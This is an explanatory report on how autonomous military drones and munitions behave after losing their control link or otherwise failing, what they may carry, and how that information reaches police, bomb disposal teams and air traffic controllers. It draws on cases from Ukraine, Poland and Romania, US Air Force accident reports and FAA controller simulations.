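# Knowing How Autonomous Military Systems Behave and What They Carry When They Fail

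## What responders need to know when an autonomous weapon or drone fails

An autonomous military system is a military aircraft, vessel, vehicle or munition that carries out some tasks without a person directing each step. Not all are armed. They fail in fairly ordinary ways: a radio drops out, an engine stops or a warhead doesn't go off. The responder is whoever has to deal with the result, and may be the system's operator, an air traffic controller, a coast guard crew, a police officer, a firefighter, a bomb disposal team or another country's air force. Responders need to know what the system will do next and what it is carrying.

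Suppose two drones come down in two villages on the same morning. They have the same foam wings, small petrol engine and smell of fuel. One is a decoy, built to draw fire from air defences, and carries only fuel and a battery. The other carries a warhead on a running timer. At the decoy, firefighters should go in fairly soon to deal with the fuel, police should photograph the markings and collect the pieces, and residents can return within hours. Nobody should go near the armed drone. Police should move people back as far as the size of the charge demands, while a bomb disposal team waits out the timer or works from a distance. Mistaking the armed drone for a decoy could kill people, which is far worse than the few hours of disruption caused by the opposite mistake.

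An unarmed drone crashed near a house in Romania on 24 August 2026. Marica reported in *Drone crashes near home in Romania’s Vrancea County* that witnesses heard a bang at about 8:30 a.m. and a householder smelled fuel, but nobody found the drone until about 1 p.m., in a walnut tree five metres from the house. The authorities evacuated everyone within roughly 300 metres. The Defence Ministry could not announce that the drone had carried no explosives until after the checks.

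In Ukraine that spring, five local people made the opposite mistake. They went to the crash sites of Shahed attack drones (an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2) and were killed when the drones exploded, according to Ukrinform's *Five killed in Ukraine as downed Russian Shahed drones detonate*. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, warned that the drones had come down intact in several regions and exploded some time later. He did not know what had caused the delay, so he could not have told anyone how long to wait.

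### Behaviour and payload

Decision logic is the set of rules, written by programmers or learned from data, that determines what a system does in a given situation. Failure behaviour is the part of that logic that takes over when something goes wrong and makes the craft return, circle, land or destroy itself. Payload is whatever the platform carries for its mission, which may be a warhead, a camera, a jammer, a non-lethal device or cargo. Lost link is the loss of the radio or satellite connection a person uses to control or monitor the system.

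On a crashed drone, the payload and the decision logic can be hard to separate. In August 2025 a drone blew a crater six metres wide in a corn field at Osiny, in eastern Poland. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Polish general Dariusz Malinowski described it as a decoy that was not armed but carried a self-destruct warhead. That description makes sense to a military planner, because the charge was not there to hit a target, but a farmer who took "unarmed" to mean safe could have been killed. For anyone near the drone, the explosive was payload, and the rule for setting it off was part of the decision logic.

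The model name doesn't establish whether a drone carries explosives either. The Gerbera is a cheap Russian foam drone that usually flies without a warhead or camera, according to Meduza's *Poland’s unwanted visitors*. But Euromaidan Press' *Poland finds what appears to be a Russian drone near Belarus border* notes that it can carry a small explosive charge. Prosecutors in Lublin found no explosives on the Gerberas that fell in their region in September 2025, as Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025) records, but that is weak evidence about whether the next one will be armed.

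### Levels of autonomy, and what happens when the link goes

The usual labels for how much a person controls a weapon come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A remotely operated platform has an operator elsewhere who actively controls it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human input. The department calls it operator-supervised if it is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Academics tend to speak of a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for supervised ones.

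These definitions are changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also include the command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If CSIS is right that decisions are moving to such software, part of the decision logic behind a wreck may never have been on board. Military doctrine is changing too. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

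A more basic problem for responders is that the labels describe who picks the target while everything works. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. In practice, an operator reportedly makes the final call on each engagement, so the drone is semi-autonomous as much because of policy as engineering. If the radio fails before that call, what the Altius does depends on the instructions its engineers wrote for that situation, and a responder can't learn those instructions from the label "semi-autonomous."

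Even an aircraft that a pilot flies by hand has to act on its own when it loses its radio link, because it can't stop and wait as a lorry can. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023), which American controllers use, defines a lost-link aircraft as one that will perform a predictable or planned manoeuvre. The uplink carries the pilot's commands and the downlink carries the aircraft's status back, so a pilot who loses only one of them may still be able to watch without steering, or steer without seeing. Short dropouts are normal. An interruption that lasts too long puts the aircraft into a formal lost-link state, according to a conference document of the ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum. From then on, the aircraft has only the instructions that were loaded beforehand.

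A military drone that loses its control signal may crash, or it may continue its attack. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned systems crash or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection. But the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, and early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, could keep pursuing a target its operator had already selected.

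### Ways of failing

The Department of Defense defines failure as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, and lists causes including human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys. The main kinds of failure, grouped by what a responder faces, are lost link, false navigation signals, mechanical faults, software faults, wrong target identification and munitions that do not explode.

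Lost link is the mildest of these, provided that the failure behaviour works. When it doesn't, the result is a flyaway, which the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025) defines as a craft that the pilot cannot control and that is not operating in a predictable or planned manner. The pilot has lost control in both cases, but a flyaway is much worse for everyone else because nobody can predict where the craft will go.

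False navigation signals don't affect a craft's engine or radio, but they make it follow its route as if it were somewhere else, so even an automatic return can end in the wrong town. With a mechanical fault, the machine can't carry out its instructions, though they are sound. A software fault means the instructions themselves are wrong, which also makes any description responders may have been given of how the machine behaves when it fails less reliable.

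A weapon can strike the wrong target even when nothing is broken. The Department of Defense applies the term "unintended engagement" to the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Just Security gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm is then allowed to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and who would be accountable for a mistake.

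Some munitions arrive but do not explode. In June 2026, police in Odesa found a Geran-2's engine, electronics and warhead in a tenth-floor flat of an 18-storey building. The warhead held 50 kg of explosive (Protz, 2026, *Bomb disposal experts defuse warhead of drone that struck apartment in Odesa*). The previous November, a Shahed hit a high-rise roof near Kyiv carrying a warhead and 21 intact submunitions, small bombs with self-destruct devices (Litnarovych, 2025, *Shahed loaded with 22 cluster bombs hits Kyiv area high rise*). Directive 3000.09 excludes unexploded ordnance and unarmed platforms, and it measures the consequences of failure by unintended engagements. That scope is reasonable for a policy on the use of force, but it means the directive offers little to someone who finds an unexploded warhead at home.

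A drone can also fail in several ways in sequence. For example, jamming might cut its link, a false signal might send it across a border, and it might then run out of fuel and crash without its warhead detonating. The police officer who finds it sees only the wreck, not the failures that led to it.

### Who has to decide what

| Responder | Decision | Fact it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Try to regain control, or end the flight | Whether the craft is following its lost-link procedure |
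| Air traffic control | Which airspace to clear, and for how long | The route and height the craft will fly next |
| Coast guard | Keep ships away from a drifting drone boat, or take it in tow | Whether its engine can restart and whether it holds a charge |
| Air force, home or foreign | Whether to shoot it down, and where | Its course, and what would fall on the people below |
| Police | How far to evacuate, and when to let people back | The size of the charge and whether a timer is running |
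| Firefighters | Whether to approach a fire or fuel leak | Whether there are explosives near it |
| Bomb disposal team | When and how to approach | What sets the charge off, and whether it can go off unprompted |
| Civil protection authority | Whom to warn | Where the craft is heading, or where the wreckage lies |

If a lost link or other failure is beyond recovery and threatens safety, the operator's last resort is to end the flight deliberately, which the FAA calls flight termination. This, too, requires the operator to know what the craft is carrying and who is underneath it.

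Some of these decisions need only one of the two facts. At 10:37 p.m. on the day of the walnut-tree crash, Romania's Defence Ministry detected two targets over the Black Sea, heading for the border. Residents of northern Tulcea County got an alert at 10:55, and three minutes later the targets vanished from radar, according to Marica. Their course was reason enough to warn people, whatever the targets were carrying. Deciding whether to shoot a drone down is harder, because the pilot can't see what is inside it. Nerozzi (2026) wrote in *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* that in September 2026 Lithuania reported explosives on a Russian drone after NATO jets had brought it down.

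Members of the public have the simplest decision to make and the least information. Wroclaw Medical University in Poland advises anyone who finds a drone not to touch it, to get at least 100 metres away in open ground and to keep others back. This is sound advice for someone who knows nothing about the payload, but police need to know more to decide where to put the cordon, because the drone could be an empty Gerbera or a Shahed carrying up to 90 kg of explosive.

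### Why both facts are necessary

Behaviour determines where and when the danger will arise. Payload determines what kind of danger it is and how far it reaches.

| | Payload known | Payload unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour known** | Clear the place the craft will reach, to the distance the charge requires, for as long as the danger lasts | Clear the right place at the right time, but plan for the largest payload the craft could carry |
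| **Behaviour unknown** | Keep the right distance, with no idea when or where the danger will end | Assume the largest payload and the longest delay, anywhere the craft might reach |

In July 2025, deminers in Ukraine's Kharkiv region knew that a Shahed had scattered fragmentation munitions, but not when each would explode. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drone hits Kharkiv, explosives detonated for up to 20 hours* reports that the munitions began going off by themselves two to six hours after the drop, and that the last exploded 20 hours later. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys new time bomb Shahed drone munitions to maximize deadliness* describes how teams had to hold wide cordons and pause their approaches until each device had exploded or specialists had made it safe. In Vrancea, the drone lay in two pieces and clearly could not fly, but residents had to leave their houses because of doubt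 about its payload.

Assuming the worst about every wreck is right for a passer-by, but it quickly strains a service with dozens to attend. Meduza reports that decoys generally make up the bulk of a Russian salvo and are meant to overload air defences. If responders treated every decoy as live, the decoys would tie up bomb disposal teams as well. When a drone is still in the air, the cautious choice isn't obvious, because shooting down an armed one over a town may drop the warhead on the town.

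### Hazards without a warhead

A drone with no weapon can still hurt the people who come to collect it. Its fuel can burn, and damaged lithium batteries can catch fire again hours after someone has put them out. A jammer that keeps transmitting after the drone comes down can block nearby police radios or the satellite navigation of aircraft overhead. Non-lethal payloads can also injure someone who picks them up, and Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal force.

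Responders who go by the airframe may also misjudge the kind of hazard. After an attack on Ukraine's Chernihiv region in April 2026, investigators found that a modified Geran-2 had carried an R-60, an air-to-air missile. Ukraine's security service, the SSU (2026), measured gamma radiation of 12 microsieverts an hour near the wreckage, compared with a natural background that is usually around 0.1 or 0.2. A responder who had recognised the drone and prepared for its standard warhead would not have brought a radiation meter.

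### Disclosure before, during and after a failure

Before deployment, the people who build and field a system can tell those who may have to deal with it how it behaves when it fails and what it carries. The Department of Defense requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give transparent feedback on system status, but these requirements are aimed at the military's own people. Civil aviation rules also inform people outside the operator's organization, because the lost-link procedure is in a document that a controller can consult.

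The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice on unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), explains that some aircraft automatically transmit the code 7400 and fly a pre-programmed profile when the control link fails. The FAA's rule for controllers, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, requires whoever sees the code to look up the procedure in the aircraft's special airworthiness certificate or operating authorisation, then coordinate so that the aircraft can carry it out. The code is useful because somebody filed that plan in advance. By itself, it shows only that the link has failed, and it carries no information about payload. The 2016 notice also warned that some aircraft would still send 7600, the older code for radio failure.

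Responders have no filed information about a hostile drone, so they have to work out from the wreckage how it behaves and what it carries. The Brussels Times' *Downed drones could still threaten lives, EU Defence Agency warns* reports the European Defence Agency's warning that a downed drone may still hold live explosives or leak chemical or radioactive substances. The agency has run a tabletop exercise on this situation at the Santa Margarida military camp, in which participants had to make devices safe, recover components for analysis and preserve evidence of who was responsible. These aims conflict, since blowing up a suspect warhead where it lies removes the danger but destroys much of the evidence. The agency plans to test the full response in the field in 2028.

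## How failure behaviour is programmed and what it lets others predict

Several parties set the instructions that an aircraft follows after losing its radio link. The manufacturer writes the logic that detects the loss and sets the order of the steps. The operating unit chooses settings such as heights and waiting times, and the crew loads a route for the day's flight. Anyone who has those instructions and knows when the link failed can work out roughly where the aircraft will be an hour later, while anyone without them has to estimate from its speed and fuel alone.

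### From the first dropout to the end of the flight

Radio links rarely stop cleanly. The NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, compare the process to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, where words go missing before the call drops. Designers therefore set a decision time, which is the longest interruption allowed before the aircraft declares a lost link. A 2020 working paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, put it at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere. A longer wait en route makes sense because an aircraft that reacted to every short dropout would be a nuisance. But a small cargo plane cruising at 160 knots covers about 20 km in those 240 seconds, and during that time its transponder gives controllers no sign of trouble.

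Designers also have to decide whether losing the uplink, the downlink or either one triggers the stored plan. On the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, only the loss of the uplink triggers it, and the Air Force calls the plan the emergency mission. If only the downlink fails, the crew stops receiving data from the aircraft, but the aircraft carries on as before. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a 2017 crash, the standard response is to switch off the uplink on purpose so that the aircraft starts its emergency mission.

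The aircraft reacts to the signal it receives, and the crew can be wrong about what that signal is. In an accident with an MQ-1B Predator, an older and smaller drone, U.S. Air Force investigators found that the crew thought both halves of the link had failed and the emergency mission had begun. But the aircraft was still responding to their controls, with the throttle at idle, and descended until it hit the ground.

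When the decision time runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400 and usually keeps to its current route for a set period. This gives controllers time to notice and move other traffic. Meanwhile, the crew tries to reconnect, for example by re-aiming the ground antenna or switching to another control station. Some aircraft climb, because a ground antenna can reach a higher aircraft from further away. Others circle at a fixed point to give the crew more time. Whoever plans the flight chooses the height and place beforehand. The next step begins after a set time or when the aircraft reaches the chosen point.

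That step is normally a stored route. On the MQ-9 it is a list of waypoints, each with its own settings, including whether the aircraft's line-of-sight transmitters are on. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires crews to plan the emergency mission before the flight, brief it whenever one crew takes over from another and check its status at least once an hour. When returning from distant areas, pilots must also delete waypoints as they pass them, until the whole route lies within radio range of the landing crew. By the end of a long flight, the stored route can therefore differ considerably from the one at take-off, and a controller or neighbouring country with a copy of the original may predict the wrong route.

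If the link comes back along the way, the pilot and the controller still have to agree on how the aircraft will rejoin its normal flight plan. If it doesn't, the aircraft lands by itself if it can. Otherwise it has to circle until a crew near the airfield takes control or the fuel runs out. A crew that expects to lose the link may choose to ditch instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes an MQ-9 whose crew, shortly before the aircraft's battery gave out, set it to circle over water near a US vessel. Investigators concluded that the crew could have saved the aircraft by setting the emergency mission to return it to its launch and recovery crew.

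An aircraft can end its flight deliberately only if some of its equipment still works when the rest has failed. *System Considerations*, a guidance text on unmanned aircraft, requires automatic recovery after a lost link in all cases. It adds that aircraft without back-up systems may need an independent termination system that a person can trigger by hand.

The rules can also change with the phase of flight. One MQ-9 Reaper lost its uplink three seconds after its pilot had throttled back on the runway. It switched to a separate "high speed lost link logic" that set the engine automatically, according to U.S. Air Force investigators. A firefighter who knew only that a Reaper that loses its link flies home would not have expected that.

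### Illustration: searching for a lost boat

Suppose a drone boat that travels at 25 km/h loses its link, and a coast guard starts looking for it 10 hours later. If the searchers don't know what the boat is programmed to do without a link, they must allow for it being anywhere within 250 km of its last known position. That circle covers about 196,000 square km, roughly the area of Senegal.

Now suppose the operator hands over the stored route and the boat stays within 10 km of it. The search area becomes a strip 250 km long and 20 km wide, or 5,000 square km. If the searchers also know the programmed speed well enough to estimate the boat's position along the route to within 10 km, the area shrinks to about 400 square km.

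The advantage grows with delay, because the circle's area grows with the square of the time and the strip's only in proportion to it. After 20 hours, the circle covers about 785,000 square km and the strip about 10,000. Real searches are messier, because coastlines cut into the circle and a boat whose engine has stopped drifts with the wind and current. The strip is also useful only if the boat is following the route. If it isn't, the coast guard will search the wrong 5,000 square km.

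The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Guide UAS Insert* sets out a procedure for such a flyaway. American wildfire crews report the drone's height, direction and remaining battery life, clear the airspace, and start searching only once its fuel or battery must have run out. Endurance gives only a rough limit on how long the drone can stay in the air, but that limit holds even when the programmed behaviour has failed.

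### The George Mason study

A known route is of little use to a controller who hasn't noticed that the link is down. Four master's students at George Mason University tried to quantify this for MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2012) used time as a proxy for predictability. A procedure passed if the controller noticed the lost link before the aircraft's first manoeuvre. In the sample procedure MITRE supplied, the aircraft made that manoeuvre three minutes after it began to signal the loss.

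A controller can learn of a lost link from the pilot's phone or radio call, or from the transponder code on the radar screen. The students modelled only the code. They took reaction times from an earlier MITRE experiment with controllers, fitted a curve to them and drew from it 200,000 times. The curve gives the chance that a controller still hasn't noticed after *t* seconds:

P(T > t) = exp[−((t − 3) / 56.7)^1.14]

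Controllers noticed after 57 seconds on average, and in 2.6 per cent of trials the aircraft manoeuvred before the controller noticed. By the same formula, about 37 per cent of controllers would not yet have noticed if the aircraft turned after one minute. That share would fall to 10 per cent after two minutes and 0.6 per cent after four.

The small percentages are uncertain because they depend on the far end of a curve fitted to limited data. When the students replaced that curve with a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the 2.6 per cent figure fell to zero. They also reported a 9.8 per cent chance of a potential loss of safe distance from another aircraft. That is close to the share of controllers who hadn't noticed after two minutes, the earliest a conflict can occur in the model. The model did not include the chance that another aircraft was on a conflicting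 course.

A bigger limitation is that the students assumed the controller already knew what the aircraft would do next. They measured whether a controller would notice in time to use that knowledge, but did not examine how the controller would get it.

The other half of their project dealt with workload. Controllers told the team that a prudent colleague would probably leave more room around a lost-link aircraft if unsure what it would do, so the students widened the gap in their model from 5 nautical miles to 15, which closes off nine times the area. They then ran three cases through a MITRE traffic program: a drone that followed instructions, one that didn't but was predictable, and one that did neither. The first case produced the most diversions, although the team had expected the number to rise from case to case. This happened because the program tends to make small changes to many aircraft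 where a human would move one or two. In the third case, the program could not keep the aircraft apart at all. The team concluded that the program needed more work before anyone used it to measure workload.

### RTCA's standard procedures

Every manufacturer and operator had its own procedures, so the students' sponsor wanted a way to compare them. An FAA advisory committee later cited a count of 41 points on which Predator and Global Hawk operations departed from the controllers' rulebook, and recommended standard lost-link procedures for large drones at high altitude.

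RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published *Guidance Material* (2023), known as DO-400. It sets out what the aircraft, the remote pilot and the controller should each do in every phase of a flight, from preparation to parking. On arrival, for example, the aircraft flies to the last point that the controller cleared it to. If it is already on a published arrival route, it finishes that route. It then goes to the starting point of the approach named in its flight plan, flies the published approach and lands. A controller with the flight plan can work all of this out without calling anybody.

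Martin Koschel, an engineer at the drone company Reliable Robotics who worked on the RTCA guidance, explained in Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link* that the FAA had previously written the procedures for each aircraft into long individual waivers. A common standard, he said, would let everyone in the airspace rely on an aircraft's behaviour without knowing its type or operator.

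Predictable behaviour can still be bad. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 drone flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport among recorded traffic, with no controller redirecting any aircraft. For drones arriving from the south-east, the standard rule sent them straight over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the busiest airports in the world. A typical flight on that path came too close to eight other aircraft, compared with seven on the normal route and four on a detour around the busy area.

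DO-400 covers only civil aircraft on instrument flight plans, and excludes small drones, helicopters and emergencies. It becomes official guidance only if the FAA adopts it. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) for the responsible committee list new work on radio links, collision avoidance and automatic taxiing, but no revision of DO-400. IFATCA, the world federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission recommended delaying the new rules for international drone operations until November 2030. None of this obliges an air force to program its armed drones in the standard way, and the scope of DO-400 doesn't mention what the aircraft is carrying.

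### What weapons add

A responder who knows where an armed drone will come down still doesn't know whether its warhead can go off when it lands. That depends on several functions that civil aircraft don't have, each of which leaves something different on the ground.

The simplest failure behaviour is making the weapon safe, which means blocking it from firing. The MQ-9 has a master arm switch for this, and the pilot must announce every time it goes on or off. The Air Force doesn't rely on the switch alone. Any MQ-9 that lands with ordnance aboard, live or inert, must go through de-arming before it taxis back, and the pilot must confirm that all switches are safe before the ground crew approaches. These precautions apply even to an undamaged aircraft on a home runway, so police at a crash site have no reason to trust a switch position reported by phone. The designer also decides whether a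 lost link makes the weapon safe automatically, and no one can tell from the outside whether it does.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and to break off or seek the operator's input if it can't. These limits protect people outside the boundary from an attack, but they don't make the explosive safe. A drone that reaches its limit while circling still has a live warhead to dispose of.

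Designers deal with that warhead in three main ways, each named in the law on mines. Self-destruction is an automatic function that detonates or destroys the munition after a set time or event. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it whole. Self-deactivation happens when a part the munition needs, such as a battery, runs out.

| Function | What responders find | What they need to know |
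|---|---|---|
| Making the weapon safe | An intact warhead, perhaps damaged by the crash | Whether the weapon was safe on impact and still is |
| Time or area limit | An intact warhead | What the weapon does when it reaches the limit |
| Self-destruction | Debris, or a whole munition that hasn't gone off | When it is due, and whether it can still go off late |
| Self-neutralisation | A munition that looks live | Whether the function worked |
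| Self-deactivation | A munition that looks live | The longest time the battery or other part could last |

Self-destruction is the most dangerous of these behaviours for anyone who arrives early, but often the best for anyone who arrives a month later, because the explosive is gone if it worked. If it failed, responders face a munition that may still explode.

The other two functions, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation, cause no blast, which is an advantage in a town. But they leave the explosive behind, and a bomb disposal team can't tell from a distance whether a munition has become harmless. A flat battery may also disable only the parts that need power. Battery life varies with temperature and age, so "dead after 30 days" is at best an estimate. A team therefore has to treat a neutralised or deactivated munition as live until a specialist has examined it. These functions mainly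 benefit people who stumble on a munition without knowing what it is.

Designers can combine these functions so that a munition still deactivates later if its self-destruction fails. The law requires this backup for some mines. If responders are told the deactivation date, they know the risk is lower after it.

### Illustration: working beside a timer

Suppose a munition will detonate within 24 hours of landing and is equally likely to do so at any moment. A team that starts work at once and stays beside it for 3.5 hours has a 3.5 ÷ 24, or about 15 per cent, chance of being there when it detonates. Few services would accept that risk to a team in order to reopen a road.

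If the team knows that the timer runs out between the sixth and the eighth hour, it can avoid the risk by finishing before the sixth hour or keeping everyone back until the eighth has passed. This knowledge alone makes the team safer, since the munition is just as powerful as before.

Without that knowledge, waiting for only part of the 24 hours makes the work riskier. If the munition hasn't exploded after 12 hours, the whole remaining chance of an explosion falls in the next 12, so the same 3.5 hours of work now carries a risk of 3.5 ÷ 12, or 29 per cent. A team that starts 3.5 hours before the deadline is certain to be there when the munition goes off. The sensible choices are to work from a distance or to wait the full 24 hours, which requires knowing when the munition landed. That isn't always easy to establish. The drone in the Romanian walnut tree, for example, lay unfound for hours.

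Real timers are unlikely to spread the risk so evenly, and some munitions never explode. The munitions around Kharkiv that went off over 20 hours posed the same problem in practice, and nobody could have given the teams there a percentage for the risk.

### How a fail-safe fails

Electronic warfare jams or falsifies the radio and navigation signals on which a system depends. It can send a returning drone to the wrong town. A false position can also lead a weapon to attack outside its permitted area while its own data show it inside. If the weapon is programmed to self-destruct on leaving that area, the same error could make it explode over the wrong village.

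Bad data can make an aircraft uncontrollable as well as send it off course. In 2013 a Reaper lost its satellite and inertial navigation and fed its autopilot false data about its attitude (its tilt). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* reports that the aircraft became uncontrollable. The cause was a malfunction, not an enemy, but the stored route was no help without correct attitude data.

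Sometimes the aircraft never receives its emergency instructions. In the 2017 crash, a landing crew took over an MQ-9A and tried to send it a new emergency mission. The pilot's screen briefly showed a message that the plan was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. When the link failed, the drone followed the previous crew's route back towards the mission area and ran out of fuel more than two hours later. This is worse for prediction than having no plan, because the crew had a definite but wrong idea of where the aircraft would go. A plan can also be corrupted after it arrives. In another accident, U.S. Air Force investigators found that a computer fault had probably corrupted an MQ-1B's emergency mission, and the aircraft flew towards a waypoint and a height that nobody had planned.

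A self-destruct timer that starts when the link fails is meant to keep the enemy from capturing the munition, but it can be hard to stop. Suppose the operator learns an hour later that the munition has come down beside a clinic. The command to stop the timer would have to travel over the failed link. The designer could let the timer stop if contact returns, but a crash may well have broken the antenna. A receiver that accepted a stop command from anyone nearby would help the clinic, but it would also let the enemy switch off the weapon in flight. In many cases the operator can only warn people how long they have, which requires a record of the timer's setting and someone to call.

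A place that was safe in the morning may not be safe by evening. The home airfield may be under attack, people fleeing the fighting may have filled a field that was empty, and a ship may have moved into the area of sea set aside for ditching. A pilot can give the aircraft a new destination if the link is working. Without a link, the aircraft continues to its preset destination unless it has sensors and rules good enough to reject the place on its own. Such rules would make the aircraft safer for people on the ground but harder for others to predict.

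### What a design can't tell about the field

A design document describes how a machine behaves when it works properly and carries the right software and plan, but responders mostly meet machines that are malfunctioning. The George Mason students assumed that everything except the link worked. The FAA's advisory committee assumed that lost links would be rare and flyaways extremely improbable among large certified drones, and it noted that estimating the likelihood of particular events was outside its task. These assumptions are reasonable for designing a procedure, but they don't show how often it will work.

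They are especially doubtful in war, because the event that cuts the link often damages something else too. An electrical fault or a missile fragment can disable both the radio and the flight computer, and jamming can block the link and satellite navigation at once. Armies also change their drones faster than anyone updates the descriptions of them, as happened when the Geran-2 was fitted with an air-to-air missile. If a munition uses learned target recognition to carry on after losing contact, even its designers may be unable to list everything it will do.

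Only records of real failures can show how often the stored plan takes over as intended, and those records are incomplete. An MQ-1 that lost its satellite link over Turkey in August 2017 never attempted its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017 was due* (2019). Another aircraft, an MQ-1B, lost its link while flying normally at 13,000 feet. U.S. Air Force investigators reported that neither radar controllers nor a fighter in the area could detect it with certainty near its programmed route. No one had found the wreckage when the investigation closed, so it is still unclear whether the aircraft tried to fly that route.

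## Experiments on telling air traffic controllers what a drone will do

Air traffic controllers have the best chance of any responders of knowing in advance what a failing drone will do, because its operator normally has to file a plan before take-off. FAA and NASA researchers have tested what controllers do with these plans by simulating lost links on realistic radar screens.

### The system in American airspace

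American controllers work from a manual called Order 7110.65. The current version, JO 7110.65BB with its third set of changes, took effect on 9 July (FAA, 2026). Its lost-link paragraph, in *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, covers transponder code 7400, which a drone sends when it loses its control link. American radar displays have shown an automatic alert for this code since November 2016, according to the *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) by CANSO, which represents the organisations that run air traffic control.

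Controllers look up a drone's lost-link procedure in a certificate of waiver or authorisation (COA). The controller makes room for the drone to fly that procedure and, when there is time, tells the supervisor so that someone records the event. If the drone departs from the procedure, the controller follows the order's rules for emergencies.

A note in an earlier edition, *5-2-6. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, lists what the lost link procedure should contain at a minimum: the route, the points where the drone will circle, its altitudes, how the crew and controllers will communicate, and where the crew will end the flight if they can't recover the aircraft. The controller had to have all this at hand in its simplest form. The list doesn't include the payload, so a controller could pass on the whole procedure and firefighters waiting at the termination point still wouldn't know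 what the drone was carrying.

Military drones come under the same system when they leave military airspace, with some exceptions. Federal agencies, including the armed forces, need a COA to fly outside restricted and warning areas, and the FAA's *Section 1. Introduction* to the order provides for sending the order to military control facilities. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, kept sending the older code 7600, according to a note in the earlier edition's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*. Controllers still had to follow the lost-link steps, which they could do only if they recognised the aircraft. Under the current order, controllers normally warn a pilot whose position transmitter seems to have failed, but they don't have to warn the pilot of a Department of Defense aircraft.

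Other rules for military flights are in a separate order that the FAA treats as sensitive. The FAA (2026) has moved the non-sensitive parts into a public order in consultation with the Department of Defense. Outsiders can't tell whether the rest contains anything more about lost links.

COAs are a poor source of lost-link routes for controllers. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, point out that COAs follow no standard format and that the FAA never intended them to give controllers these routes. Even if a COA includes the route, a busy controller may not find it in time. Their team at the FAA's technical centre tried two remedies: giving controllers the route when the link fails, and printing it beforehand on charts they already use.

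### Delivering the route after the link fails

Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested the first remedy on cruising traffic in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*. They recruited ten working controllers from seven facilities, with a median of 24.5 years' experience. All but one had handled drones, mostly Global Hawks and Predators. Each controller worked alone in a simplified copy of a high-altitude sector in northern California, without the assistant many normally have.

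Over three days, each controller ran 14 scenarios of about half an hour. In one, the drone kept its link, and in another it lost its link but stayed on its flight plan. In the other 12, the drone sent code 7400 and later turned onto a new route. The controller received that route either 1 or 4 minutes after the code appeared, and the drone made its first turn either 2 or 4 minutes after that. These 12 scenarios covered every combination of these times and three ways of delivering the route.

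In some scenarios the drone's pilot read the route over the radio, and in others a researcher playing the supervisor handed over a printed copy. In both cases the controller had to type in the route, which was fairly long, with seven elements. In the rest, the route appeared on the controller's screen, and the controller could add it to the flight plan with a few clicks. Entering the route matters because the computer then alerts neighbouring sectors that the drone is coming. The drone always turned at a named point on its old route. The researchers had considered having it turn after a fixed time, but then nobody could have entered exactly where it would turn in advance.

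The team recorded losses of separation (aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow), flight times and distances, radio calls, and the time controllers took to enter the route. The controllers also rated their workload on a keypad every three minutes and filled in a questionnaire after each scenario.

| | Pilot reads route by radio | Supervisor hands over printout | Route appears on screen |
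|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured** | | | |
| Average time from receiving the route to final entry | 228 seconds | 110 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Average number of radio calls per scenario | 74 | 68 | 70 |
| **Rated by controllers, from 1 to 10** | | | |
| Workload caused by the lost link | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Overall safety | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Effectiveness of the delivery method | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

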